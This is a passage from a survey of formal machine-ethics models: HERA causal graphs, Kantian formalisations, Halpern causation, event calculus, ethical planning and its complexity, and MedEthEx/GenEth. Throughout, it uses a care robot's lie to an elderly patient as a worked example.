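| Utilitarian | Permissible | Forbidden | Permissible | Forbidden | Permissible | Forbidden |
| Double effect | Permissible | Not applicable | Permissible | Not applicable | Forbidden | Not applicable |
| Pareto | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible | Forbidden | Permissible | Permissible |

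Lindner and colleagues leave unsettled how the principle of double effect applies to refraining from lying. Refraining appears in none of their equations, because they hold that it may let harm happen but never directly causes it. Their table therefore marks the principle as not applicable, although their text calls refraining permissible. The conditions as written would forbid it, because an act with no consequences has no good intended consequence and no positive total value. A robot that applied them literally would have no permissible option in the Mr Smith case.

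The verdict on the boat looks wrong to many people, since the crew seems to kill one man to save three. Lindner and colleagues answer that throwing him overboard is not a but-for cause of his death, because he would otherwise have gone down with the ship. HERA's test therefore excludes his death from the consequences of the act, and the balance is +3.

That is true of the model, but the throw passes the ban on bad means because the man's death does not cause the others' survival. If the program keeps the throw and makes the man survive in the water, the boat still floats. The others live because his weight has left the boat, and the model has no variable for that. An illustrative repair adds one, *overboard := throw*, makes the sinking and the man's death depend on it, and gives it −1 as a harm in its own right. Being overboard is then a but-for cause of the three survivals, so double effect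 forbids the throw. John Mikhail treats the footbridge case similarly, putting the battery rather than the death on the trunk of the act tree.

With that change, the Pareto principle permits refraining as well, since throwing the man now has a bad consequence that refraining lacks. Adding one event has changed two entries in the table without changing any principle.

### Where the designer puts the minus one

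A consequentialist attaches the −1 in Mr Smith's model to the false belief, while Lindner and colleagues suggest that a deontologist could attach it to the lie itself. The principle of double effect forbids the lie in both versions. In the first, the false belief is a bad means. In the second, the false belief has utility 0, and the principle forbids the lie because the act itself is bad.

The utilitarian formula counts only consequences, so moving the −1 from the false belief to the act removes it from the sum and raises the total for lying from 4 to 5. This doesn't change the verdict when refraining scores −5, but it could in a closer case. Suppose deception is worth −3, health +1 and its absence −1. Assigning the −3 to the false belief gives lying a score of −2 and refraining −1, so the lie is forbidden. Assigning it to the act instead raises the score for lying to +1, which makes the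 lie permissible.

The Pareto principle also ignores the value of acts. Once the false belief has utility 0, lying has no bad consequence and still brings health, so it dominates refraining, and the principle forbids the robot from being honest. A designer who moved the −1 to take lying more seriously would get the opposite result if the robot used this principle.

A misplaced −1 can be dangerous outside thought experiments. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* describes a smart home, built with a reimplementation of HERA called Juno, that would not evacuate its residents during a fire. The designers had assigned −1 to the lights, for the electricity they use, and +10 to the residents' safety. Because it was dark, the residents needed the lights to find their way out. This made the lights a bad means to a good end, so the principle of double effect ruled out the evacuation even though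 the total was positive.

The designers could not agree on a remedy at first, but later leaned towards making electricity consumption a separate consequence of the lights being on. The −1 would then be a side effect, because using electricity does not cause anyone to escape. This would not be quite enough in the simplified model they print. Double effect also requires a good intention, and neither listed intention, that the lights be on and that people leave the house, has a positive utility. The residents' safety would have to be listed as an intention too.

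A designer sometimes does not know what value to give a consequence. Lindner and colleagues therefore let a robot hold several models at once, each with a probability. They demonstrate this with a problem called Cake or Death, in which a robot is unsure whether it is right to bake people a cake or to kill three of them. The robot starts with four equally likely models, which cover every combination of cakes being good or bad and deaths being good or bad. It then sees someone praise a cake and someone condemn a death, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. The probability of the model in which cakes are good and deaths are bad rises from 0.25 to 0.64.

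The robot's confidence that a principle permits an act is the total probability of the models in which the principle permits it. After the two observations, baking scores 0.80 under both the utilitarian principle and double effect, and 0.96 under Pareto. Killing scores 0.20, 0.20 and 0.36. Suppose a robot gave a probability of 0.9 to the model in which Mr Smith's false belief is bad and 0.1 to one in which it is harmless. It would be fully confident that the lie is permissible under the utilitarian principle, but its confidence under double effect would be only 0.1. Lindner and colleagues demonstrated the method for uncertainty about values and left uncertainty about causes and intentions to later work.

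### Persons and goals in place of utilities

None of these numbers shows whose health or whose false belief is at stake. Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, drop the utilities and identify the people affected. Under Kant's formula, we must treat humanity never merely as a means but always also as an end. Their model keeps the acts, consequences, equations and options, and adds background facts, the goals of each act, and the "moral patients", the people who count morally. An "affects" relation records which acts and consequences affect which people, and whether they do so positively or negatively.

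An act treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals affects the person positively and none affects them negatively. Lindner and Bentzen offer two readings of "means". On the narrower reading, an act treats a person as a means if the act, or something it causes, both affects the person and is a cause of a goal. The wider reading requires only that the act or something it causes affects the person. The act is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also someone it treats as an end.

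The two readings differ on the trolley problem. The narrower reading permits throwing the switch because the death on the side track does nothing to save the five. On the wider reading, the person on the side track is also a means, and the act is forbidden because none of its goals benefits that person. Lindner and Bentzen think the narrower reading is closer to ordinary speech, but they leave the choice to the modeller.

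The principle can also forbid an act that harms nobody. In one example, Bob gives Alice flowers only because her delight will make Celia happy. Everyone gains, and the gift is permissible under both utilitarianism and double effect. The Kantian program forbids it because Alice's happiness is a means to Bob's goal and not part of it. If the designer adds Alice's happiness to the goals, the gift becomes permissible. This standard is demanding, and Lindner and Bentzen accept that it requires a passenger to count the taxi driver's earnings among the goals of the ride.

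In other cases the principle is more lenient than double effect. It permits amputating a man's leg to save his life, because the goal benefits the same person whom the amputation harms. The same reasoning applies to the lie to Mr Smith. In an illustrative encoding, the false belief affects him negatively, his health affects him positively, and his health is the goal. The robot uses him as a means but also treats him as an end, so the lie is permissible. If the robot deceived him to benefit a neighbour's health, he would be only a means, and the lie would be forbidden. The format therefore captures a distinction that the utilities do not represent. Oddly, a program named after Kant, who was notoriously strict about lying, permits this lie, but Lindner and Bentzen say that they do not aim at a correct interpretation of Kant.

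In the boat case, too, the verdict depends on which event the "affects" relation records as harming the big man. If it is the throw itself, he is a means but not an end, and the throw is forbidden. If it is only his death, nothing the throw causes affects him, because the throw does not cause his death under the but-for test. The throw is then permissible on both readings.

Another difficulty is that the basic principle permits Bob to let Alice drown, since he does not use her for anything. Lindner and Bentzen add a rule that, among permissible acts, the agent should choose one whose goals benefit the most people. They could not handle Kant's example of a man who wastes his talents, since laziness and hard work both benefit him.

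Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, found that users had trouble specifying the goals of each act, so they made Juno infer them. Users list the goals of the whole system, and a consequence counts as a goal of an act if it is on that list and the act causes it. (Juno can also change its values and goals with the situation.) This is practical, but it makes intention depend on results. If John tries to deceive Sally but accidentally tells her the truth, he causes no deception, so the inferred goals would not show that he meant to deceive her.

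*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) objects that the approach rests on an informal and subjective notion of what it means to affect someone. The objection is fair, since the model doesn't determine whether or how flowers affect Alice. But the utilities in the other HERA models also come from the designer's judgement, and a plus or a minus is at least easier to agree on than a number.

### Harms that would have happened anyway

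The big man on the boat is an example of pre-emption, in which one cause produces an outcome and stops a backup cause from doing so. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Suzy's throw is not a but-for cause, yet almost everyone would say she broke the bottle.

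Halpern's remedy is to hold some of the facts fixed. An event is a cause of an outcome if both happen and, with some set of other variables held at their actual values, changing the event would remove the outcome. A cause must also have no superfluous parts. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, and with that held fixed, the bottle survives if Suzy does not throw. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) acknowledges that holding facts fixed looks somewhat ad hoc at first, and explains that Suzy's throw is a but-for cause on the condition that Billy's rock does not hit.

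The same reasoning applies to the boat. When the crew throws the man, the ship does not sink. With that held fixed, he would live if nobody threw him, so throwing him causes his death. This describes what happened better, but it does not change the verdict under double effect. Counting his death as −1 lowers the balance from +3 to +2, which is still positive, and his death is still not what saves the others. To forbid the throw, the designer needs the extra variable for being overboard.

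Halpern's definition of causation does change the verdict of a simpler principle. The University of Edinburgh's *Machine Ethics Hands-On Session*, a set of teaching slides on HERA, lists a Do No Harm principle that forbids any act that causes negative consequences. This principle allows the crew to throw a man into the sea under the but-for test, but not under Halpern's definition.

Sarmiento and colleagues consider such cases a serious gap in machine ethics, including in HERA. In their example, a loudspeaker factory discharges wastewater into a lake, and the village downstream loses its drinking water. A few hours later, a medicine factory whose treatment plant has broken down discharges enough wastewater to have done the same damage. By the but-for test, the loudspeaker factory did not cause the loss, because the village would have lost its water anyway. If, for illustration, the loudspeakers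 are worth +1 and the loss of water −10, double effect permits production under the but-for test, with a balance of +1, but forbids it under Halpern's definition, with a balance of −9.

Richer definitions take more computation. The but-for test needs one recalculation for each pair of events, while a program using Halpern's definition may have to try many sets of variables to freeze, and each added variable doubles the number of possible sets. According to *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026), deciding whether something is a cause in a model with true-or-false variables is NP-complete under both the original Halpern-Pearl definition and Halpern's modified definition. The work can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the model. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and Halpern proved in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) that the version between these two is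 harder still. The amount of computation also depends on the kind of graph. The modified definition needs only polynomial time for fault trees, the diagrams in which engineers trace how failures combine. Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan, in *Benchmarking Machine Ethics*, describe the field as characterised by toy examples, and in a graph the size of Mr Smith's, a program can quickly try every set.

The designer probably has a heavier burden. Halpern's definition works in the boat case only because the model has a variable for whether the ship sinks. A designer who noticed that the big man dies either way might leave the ship out of the big man's equation and write *big_man_dies := throw or not throw*. That gives the right outcome under both options but leaves nothing to freeze, so the throw no longer counts as a cause.

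Researchers also disagree about which definition of causation to use. Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that one is right, and thinks the best anyone can do is show that it is useful. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) proposes another. The choice matters if the two factories start production at the same moment. Sarmiento and colleagues use a definition based on the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, on which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Under their definition, each factory is a cause of the water loss. Under Halpern's, only the two launches together are a cause, and each is "part of a cause". A program that used Halpern's definition and checked only whether a single launch was a cause would clear both factories.

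## Acts and consequences that unfold over time

A HERA model does not represent change over time. Each variable has a single truth value, and each option contains exactly one act. That is enough to model the lie to Mr Smith as a single choice, but a care robot works in the same household for months. Suppose the robot lies on Monday and can confess on any later day. In a causal graph, the designer would need a separate variable for Mr Smith's belief on each day, with an equation stating that he still believes what he believed the day before unless somebody has corrected him, so most of the graph would only record that nothing had changed.

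### Facts that last until something ends them

The event calculus, which Bob Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986, avoids this problem. It describes the world with fluents, which are properties that can change over time, and with events that start or end them. A fluent that has started continues until some event ends it. Two statements therefore cover Mr Smith's whole week:

```
effect(lie, false_belief).
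effect(confess, neg(false_belief)).
```

If the robot lies at time 0 and confesses at time 3, the false belief holds at times 1, 2 and 3 but not at time 4.

*Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2015) adapts the event calculus to moral dilemmas. It distinguishes actions, which occur only if an agent performs them, from automatic events, which occur as soon as their preconditions hold. It also allows fluents that last for only one time point, such as the presence of a moving train on a section of track.

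They write all this in answer set programming. The programmer states facts and rules, and a solver finds the sets of statements that satisfy every rule and contain nothing without support. The rule for lasting facts looks roughly like this:

```
holds(F,T+1) :- holds(F,T), not clipped(F,T), not nonInertial(F).
```

Here `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". A fluent F holds at the next time point if it holds now, no event ends it now, and it is not short-lived. `not` means that the program cannot derive the statement that follows, so adding a fact can remove an earlier conclusion. For example, once somebody adds the confession at time 3, the program no longer concludes that Mr Smith is deceived at time 4.

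### Four linked models

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, divide a moral decision among four models.

| Model | What it contains | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Action model | Initial facts, and events with their preconditions and effects | A list of what occurs and what holds at each time |
| Causal model | Rules for tracing consequences | A list of which events led to which |
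| Model of the good | Values or rights, with weights | A positive or negative weight for each event |
| Model of the right | Ethical principles | A verdict on each act under each principle |

The action and causal models contain no ethics. This is a response to earlier programs, including one by Pereira and Saptawijaya, in which the designer's description of a trolley case already labelled the killing as intentional or not, so these programs only looked up the answer the designer had given them.

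The test case is a doctor who must choose between three experimental treatments for a harrowing disease. The figures are per 100 patients.

| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 |

Thirty of Gamma's cures depend on organs from the thirty patients whom it kills. In simplified form, the rules for those patients are:

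```
effect(give(gamma), negImpact(30)).
prec(negImpact(30), kill(30)).
effect(kill(30), posImpact(30)).
prec(posImpact(30), cure(30)).
```

Giving Gamma makes a harmful impact true, which is the precondition for thirty deaths. The deaths make a beneficial impact true, which is the precondition for thirty cures. The causal model follows these links from event to fluent to event, and concludes that the cures are a consequence of the deaths. With plainer names and without the markers for time and simulation, one rule for double effect then reads:

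```
forbidden(Act) :- leads_to(Act, Harm), bad(Harm),
                  leads_to(Harm, Benefit), good(Benefit).
```

Under one rule, an act is impermissible if it leads to something bad that then leads to something good. The rule contains no details specific to particular cases, such as organs or trains, so it applies to any case without changes.

Berreby and colleagues ran the case with two models of the good. In one, the doctor values helpfulness, so each cure counts +1 and each death −1. The totals are −5 for Alpha, 5 for Beta and 20 for Gamma. In the other, the doctor respects the right to life, and any event that involves people without violating that right counts as good. Unchanged patients therefore also count +1, and the totals become 60, 50 and 40.

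| Principle | Permitted if helpfulness is the good | Permitted if the right to life is the good |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | Gamma | Alpha |
| Benefits must outweigh costs | Beta, Gamma | All three |
| Least bad worst consequence | Alpha | Alpha |
| Double effect | Beta | Alpha, Beta |
| Code of conduct against killing | None | None |
| Kant's formula of the end in itself | None | None |

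Changing one model reverses the utilitarian verdict. Because the models are separate, the reason is easy to find, and so are weak definitions. A sugar pill that cured nobody would score 100 on the right-to-life count, higher than all three treatments. The rule for Kant's formula forbids any act with a consequence that involves people and is not the act's aim. Leaving a patient unchanged is such a consequence, so the rule would also forbid a drug that cured 99 patients and left one as ill as before.

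### Omissions and prevented events

The 2017 framework judges one act per simulation and has no relation for events that an act stopped from happening. Prevention is awkward to store because a list of what occurred does not include the thing prevented. Berreby and colleagues had already dealt with this in their 2015 program for the footbridge case, whose output includes these lines:

```
occurs(push(group3, main(2)), 0).
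occurs(crash(group3, main(2)), 2).
prevents(crash(group3, main(2)), crash(group1, main(4))).
impermissible(push(group3, main(2)), 0).
```

Group 3 is the man on the bridge, and group 1 is the five workmen further along the main track. The crash into the workmen never occurs, and appears only as the event that the crash into the man prevents. This link makes hitting the man a means of saving the five.

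Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2018), in *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics*, give a general definition. An event E prevents an automatic event U under three conditions:

1. E ends a fluent that U needs, or that another automatic event needs in order to cause U.
2. All the other preconditions of U hold.
3. U does not occur.

Under the second condition, an act does not count as preventing an event that would not have happened even without the act. For example, a robot that removes a loose rug does not prevent Mr Smith's fall if he spends the whole day in bed.

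The 2018 version also handles plans of several acts, and it treats omissions as events. An omission occurs when an agent could perform an act but does not, and its causal effects are the opposite of the act's. If the robot keeps quiet on Tuesday, a program can therefore attribute Mr Smith's continuing false belief to that silence as well as to Monday's lie. To stop the same omission from recurring at every time point, the program treats an act as impossible immediately after its omission. With one time point per day, this oddly means that a robot that kept quiet on Tuesday could not confess on Wednesday.

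Four causal relations replace the single "consequence" of the earlier framework.

| | The later event is automatic | The later event is somebody's act or omission |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier event makes a precondition true | Causes | Enables |
| The earlier event ends a precondition | Prevents | Excludes |

If John tells Pat where Sam is and Pat harms Sam, John enables Pat's act and Pat causes the harm. Berreby and colleagues do not extend enabling along a chain, because they think this would require a further philosophical position.

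This matters for Mr Smith because he chooses to exercise. If the designer encodes the exercise as an automatic event, the lie causes the improvement in his health. If the designer encodes it as his own act, the lie only enables the exercise and does not cause the improvement. The false belief is then the only consequence of the lie with a moral value, so a rule against purely harmful acts would forbid the lie, even though the robot told it to improve his health.

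### Causes that overlap

The definition of causation by Sarmiento and colleagues, which counts both factories as causes when they pollute the lake at the same moment, also belongs to this family of action languages. In their notation, every event *e* has a triggering condition tri(*e*). The central definition is short:

(e′, t′) is an actual cause of (e, t) if and only if (e′, t′) is a NESS-cause of (tri(e), t).

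To find the NESS-causes, a program starts with a set of facts that were true at time *t* and together sufficient for the condition, where every fact in the set is needed. For each fact, it finds the event that last changed it from false to true. The program then repeats the search for whatever triggered that event, and stops when it reaches an agent's own act or the start of the story.

This is why the order of the two factories matters. If the loudspeaker factory discharges first, its wastewater raises the pollution above the limit. The medicine factory's later discharge adds pollution but does not change "above the limit" from false to true, so its chain ends there. Only the loudspeaker factory caused the loss of drinking water. Under the but-for test, neither factory caused the loss, whatever the order.

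In another example, based on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, a person is strapped to electrodes in a circuit with a voltage source and three parallel switches. Switch 1 starts closed. One person opens it while another closes switch 2. Then a third person closes switch 3 just as a fourth turns on the voltage, and the victim gets a shock. By the but-for test, only turning on the voltage caused the shock, since the current could have flowed through switch 2 or switch 3 alone. Sarmiento and colleagues also count closing switch 2 and closing switch 3 as causes. Whether the person at switch 3 deserves less blame because switch 2 was already closed is, for them, a separate question about responsibility.

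Overlapping causes can also affect a robot's explanations. Suppose Mr Smith's daughter phones just as the robot lies, and either her plea or the lie would have been enough to make him exercise. By the but-for test, the false belief did not cause his health. HERA would still forbid the lie under double effect, but because its only remaining consequence is bad. If the system uses NESS-causes instead and encodes his exercise as an automatic event, the false belief is a cause of his health, and the robot can report that it used a bad means.

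Sarmiento and colleagues prove that their program derives exactly the causes that meet the definition. But they leave prevention to later work, so the definition does not cover an agent who could have stopped the pollution but did nothing.

### Judging a whole plan

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of acts leading from an initial state to a goal. Judging each act separately can give the wrong result. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) point out in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* that a utilitarian who did this could never accept a temporary loss, even one needed for a much larger gain later.

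*Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) describes a planning problem as a tuple of variables, acts, an initial state and a goal. Each act has preconditions and effects, and a separate function assigns a utility to every act and fact. An illustrative version of Mr Smith's case needs three acts.

| Act | Precondition | Effect |
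|---|---|---|
| Lie | None | He has a false belief |
| Lead an exercise session | He has the false belief | He is healthy |
| Confess | He has the false belief | He no longer has it |

The goal is for him to be healthy. Health has a value of +5, its absence −5, and the false belief −1, as in HERA. All three acts are neutral.

A plan satisfies the deontological principle if none of its acts has a negative utility. It satisfies the utilitarian principle if no reachable state has a higher total utility than the plan's final state. It satisfies "do no harm" if it causes none of the bad facts in that final state. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel also define double effect for plans, which requires, among other things, that no bad fact in the final state was a means to the goal.

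| Principle | Lie, exercise | Lie, exercise, confess |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Permissible | Permissible |
| Utilitarian | Forbidden | Permissible |
| Do no harm | Forbidden | Permissible |
| Double effect | Forbidden | Permissible |

If the robot confesses at the end, the lie is acceptable under every principle, even if the robot has deceived Mr Smith for years. The principles are applied only to the final state, when he no longer holds the false belief. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel acknowledge this limitation and suggest adding facts that become true when a harm happens and stay true permanently. A fact such as "he has been deceived", with a utility of −1, would make the longer plan fail "do no harm". The plan would still pass double effect, because the exercise depends on the false belief and not on the added fact. The simplest remedy is to give the lie itself a negative utility.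 Both plans then fail the deontological principle, and therefore also double effect, which includes that principle.

### Explaining a plan by comparing it with another

The system explains a verdict with the smallest set of statements that is enough to determine it. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) gives the example of a plan that involves lying, where the reason is *Bad(lying)*. If a plan contains two bad acts, either is enough to make it impermissible, but a user has to remove both to repair the plan.

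A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "Why A rather than B?" Krarup and colleagues imagine a railway conductor whose planner follows "do no harm" and has not pulled the trolley lever, so five people will die. The conductor wants to know why the planner left the lever alone rather than pulling it.

1. The system turns the question into a constraint: the new plan must pull the lever and satisfy "do no harm".
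2. The planner looks for such a plan and finds none, so the system drops the principle but keeps the pull.
3. The system computes the reasons for both verdicts. Refraining does not cause the five deaths, while pulling causes one.
4. It states the two plans, verdicts and reasons side by side.

The conductor can then repeat the question under utilitarianism, which permits pulling the lever.

The method needs a second plan to compare with the first. The trolley model provides one because "refrain" is an explicit act, and the goal requires only that some act has been done. In Mr Smith's model, no plan in which the robot stays honest makes him healthy, so the method would have no second plan for explaining why the robot did not stay honest unless the designer weakened the goal.

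Krarup and colleagues tested the explanations online with 300 participants and analysed the answers of 245. Each participant read a robot's judgement on the trolley problem, with an explanation based on one of three principles, and then predicted the robot's judgement on the footbridge case. People who had read a utilitarian explanation thought it more likely that the robot would approve of pushing the man than did people who had read a deontological or "do no harm" explanation, so they had evidently learned something about the principle. Contrastive explanations did not do significantly better than plain ones, perhaps because readers of the plain ones worked out the contrast for themselves.

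### The cost of checking a plan

Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel also prove how hard it is to check a finished plan against each principle. The Asimovian principle, named after Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, forbids a plan that ends in any harm another plan would have avoided.

| Principle | What a program has to examine | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Each act in the plan | Polynomial |
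| Do no harm | The plan with any combination of acts removed | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | The plan with any combination of effects removed | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarian | Every state that any plan could reach | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimovian | Every plan that might avoid one of the harms | PSPACE-complete |

Checking a plan against the deontological principle takes time proportional to the plan's length. In a co-NP-complete problem, a violation is easy to confirm once found, but every known method may have to search exponentially many combinations for one. PSPACE-complete problems, which include planning itself, are at least as hard and probably harder.

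The test has to remove combinations of acts because causes can back each other up. If a plan lights a room with both a lamp and a candle, removing either leaves the room bright, and only removing both shows that the light was a means to the goal. A plan with 20 acts has over a million subsets of acts. Krarup and colleagues avoid searching through them by counting a harm as caused if it holds at the end and some act in the plan has it as an effect. A program can check this in one pass, but it will also count an act as causing a harm that was already there.

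Utilitarianism is among the hardest principles to apply to whole plans, because the program has to check that no other plan leads to a better outcome, although it seemed the easiest when the robot had two options and a few numbers to add. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022) proves that deciding whether an agent faces a moral conflict, meaning that no plan satisfies all its values, is also PSPACE-complete.

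These results describe worst cases, and short plans remain manageable. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) gives the growth rate for finding an optimal plan from *n* acts as 2ⁿ if their order does not matter and *n*! if it does, which for ten acts is 1,024 against 3,628,800. The paper concludes that agents with limited time and memory have to accept less than optimal plans to keep the task feasible, and that what counts as a competent decision differs between a robot in a classroom and one in fast traffic. An exhaustive check that is feasible for a care robot planning next week's exercises would take too long for a car about to brake.

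### Uncertain consequences

All these formats assume that the designer knows what each act will do. Even the doctor's case replaces a 30 per cent chance of a cure with 30 cures among 100 patients, which does not help a doctor who has only one patient.

Upreti, Ciupa and Belle (2025), in *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners*, propose a framework that puts probabilities into the description. It has a set of contextual factors *c*, such as road conditions or a patient's state, and a set of ethical aims *e*, such as minimising harm. The program chooses the act *a* with the highest expected utility:

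U(a) = Σᵢ Σⱼ P(cᵢ) · P(eⱼ | cᵢ) · u(a | cᵢ, eⱼ)

P(cᵢ) is the probability of a factor, and P(eⱼ | cᵢ) is the priority of an aim when that factor is present. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Mr Smith is either fit or has a weak heart, and that health has priority 0.6 and honesty 0.4 in both situations. For health, the lie is worth +5 if he is fit and −20 if his heart is weak. For honesty, it is worth −1 either way. Not lying is worth 0. If the chance of a weak heart is 10 per cent, the lie scores 1.1 and the robot tells it, but at 20 per cent the lie scores −0.4 and the robot does not lie.

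The proposal is not yet a working system, and its definitions need some repair. Upreti and colleagues require the probabilities of the factors to add up to 1, which makes sense only if exactly one factor is present. But a patient can have both of the factors in their medical examples, a critical condition and a history of heart disease. A designer would therefore need a separate entry for each combination of factors, and every new yes-or-no factor doubles the number of combinations. The formula also adds up good and bad results without recording which led to which, so a robot that used it alone could take account of Mr Smith's heart but could not apply the doctrine of double effect.

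## Evaluations as lists of duties satisfied or violated

### One number for each act

Upreti and colleagues' formula gives each act a single number. An older program called Jeremy does the same with much simpler input. It implements Jeremy Bentham's version of utilitarianism, which counts only pleasure and displeasure and gives everyone equal weight. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, explain how it works. The user describes each possible act, names the people it affects, and chooses a phrase for how pleasant the result will be for each person and another for how likely it is. Jeremy turns "very pleasurable" into 2 and "very displeasurable" into −2, with 1, 0 and −1 between them, and turns the three grades of likelihood into 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. It then adds up the products:

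score(act) = Σ pleasure × likelihood, over all the people affected

Suppose the lie is somewhat likely to leave Mr Smith very pleased with his health, and honesty is very likely to leave him somewhat displeased. The lie scores 2 × 0.5 = 1 and honesty scores −1 × 0.8 = −0.8, so Jeremy recommends the lie. The deception affects the sum only if Mr Smith finds out and minds. The sum also doesn't show who gains and who loses. An act that is very likely to delight one person and make another miserable scores 0, the same as an act that leaves both indifferent.

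Anderson and colleagues think a machine could follow this theory at least as well as people do, because it would do the arithmetic strictly and impartially. But they reject the theory because it can permit killing one person to save five. They prefer the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of seven prima facie duties, each of which a stronger duty can override: fidelity to promises, reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (not doing harm) and self-improvement. Because doing good and avoiding harm are separate duties, a benefit does not automatically cancel a harm of the same size. But Ross left conflicts between duties to intuition, which lets people rationalise what they already wanted to do. A program based on his duties therefore needs a list of numbers for each act and a rule for comparing the lists.

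### From features to a principle

Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, define such a format in five steps. The right-hand column is an illustrative encoding of Mr Smith's case.

| Term | How the format represents it | Mr Smith's case |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | An integer for the degree to which an act has the feature (positive) or lacks it (negative) | The lie has deception +1 and health benefit +2 |
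| Duty | An integer for how far the act satisfies (positive) or violates (negative) a duty to maximise or minimise a feature | Minimise deception: −1; maximise health benefit: +2 |
| Act | The list of its duty values | Lie (−1, +2); honesty (+1, −2) |
| Case | The list for one act minus the list for the other | Lie minus honesty: (−2, +4) |
| Principle | One or more sets of lower bounds on these differences | Prefer an act if it is at most 2 worse on deception and at least 3 better on health |

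In symbols, Δdᵢ is the difference between the two acts on duty *i*, and vᵢⱼ is the lower bound for that duty in set *j*:

p(a₁, a₂) ← (Δd₁ ≥ v₁₁ ∧ … ∧ Δdₙ ≥ vₙ₁) ∨ … ∨ (Δd₁ ≥ v₁ₘ ∧ … ∧ Δdₙ ≥ vₙₘ)

Act a₁ is preferable to a₂ if the differences meet every bound in at least one set. Under the made-up principle in the table, the robot should lie to Mr Smith.

The subtraction loses some information, since a choice between no deception and mild deception gives the same difference as a choice between mild and serious deception. Like other lists of good and bad results, these lists leave out what caused what. A designer could add the feature "uses a harm as a means", but would then have to work out its value by hand, whereas a program can calculate it from a causal graph.

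### A patient who refuses treatment

Anderson and colleagues first used this kind of format in MedEthEx, a program that advises healthcare workers on one type of dilemma. When a competent adult refuses a treatment that a healthcare worker has recommended, the worker must decide whether to try again to change the patient's mind or accept the decision as final.

MedEthEx uses three of the four duties in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress: nonmaleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy. Each integer has a fixed meaning. On nonmaleficence, −2 means that the act will probably lead to severe harm that the worker could have prevented, and +2 means that it will probably prevent severe harm. The beneficence scale rates the act's effect on the patient's quality of life in the same way. On autonomy, trying again always counts as −1. Accepting the patient's decision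 counts as +2 if the worker believes it is fully autonomous and +1 otherwise. A fully autonomous patient understands the situation and is free of both outside pressure and internal constraints such as pain or irrational fear.

The possible harm can be absent, moderate or severe, the possible benefit also has three levels, and the decision is either fully autonomous or not. That gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 cases. The program learned from four of them. Each list in the table gives the values for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, in that order.

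| The patient | Try again | Accept | Better act | Better act minus the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs | (+2, +2, −1) | (−2, −2, +2) | Accept | (−4, −4, +3) |
| Refuses a drug that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours about its safety | (0, +1, −1) | (0, −1, +1) | Accept | (0, −2, +2) |
| Has incurable cancer and refuses chemotherapy that would add a few months, convinced that he is cancer-free | (+1, +1, −1) | (−1, −1, +1) | Try again | (+2, +2, −2) |
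| Refuses safe surgery on a large facial growth that has made him an outcast, apparently out of depression | (0, +2, −1) | (0, −2, +1) | Try again | (0, +4, −2) |

From these, MedEthEx learned that one act is preferable to another if any of the following lines is true. N, B and A stand for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy.

```
ΔN ≥ −4  and  ΔB ≥ −4  and  ΔA ≥ 3
ΔN ≥ −1  and  ΔB ≥ −3  and  ΔA ≥ −1
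ΔN ≥ 1   and  ΔB ≥ −4  and  ΔA ≥ −2
ΔN ≥ −4  and  ΔB ≥ 3   and  ΔA ≥ −2
```

No difference can be lower than −4, so a bound of −4 excludes nothing. The top line therefore means that the worker should accept any fully autonomous refusal, whatever the harm. As Anderson and colleagues state the whole principle, the worker should challenge a decision that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would violate nonmaleficence at all or severely violate beneficence. The principle fits Ross's view that avoiding harm matters more than doing good, although nobody had programmed that view into MedEthEx. It also gives the expected answer in the 14 cases the program had not seen.

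Mr Smith's reluctance to exercise almost fits this dilemma. If the robot judged that his refusal was not fully autonomous and that skipping the exercises would harm him, the principle would favour trying again. But trying again scores −1 on autonomy whether the robot reasons with him or tells him about the junkyard. None of the three duties concerns honesty, so MedEthEx cannot distinguish persuasion from deceit.

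### How GenEth learns

MedEthEx started with its duties and scales already in place, whereas GenEth builds them up in dialogue with an ethicist. Both programs use inductive logic programming, a machine-learning technique that infers logical rules from examples. The rules must cover every positive example and no negative one.

Anderson and Anderson demonstrate the method with a car that can take over from its driver. In their first case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object ahead, and the car should leave the driver in control. Taking over and leaving the driver in control do equally well on preventing a collision and staying in lane, but leaving the driver in control scores 2 higher on respect for autonomy, so the case is (0, 0, 2). GenEth reverses the signs to produce a negative example, (0, 0, −2).

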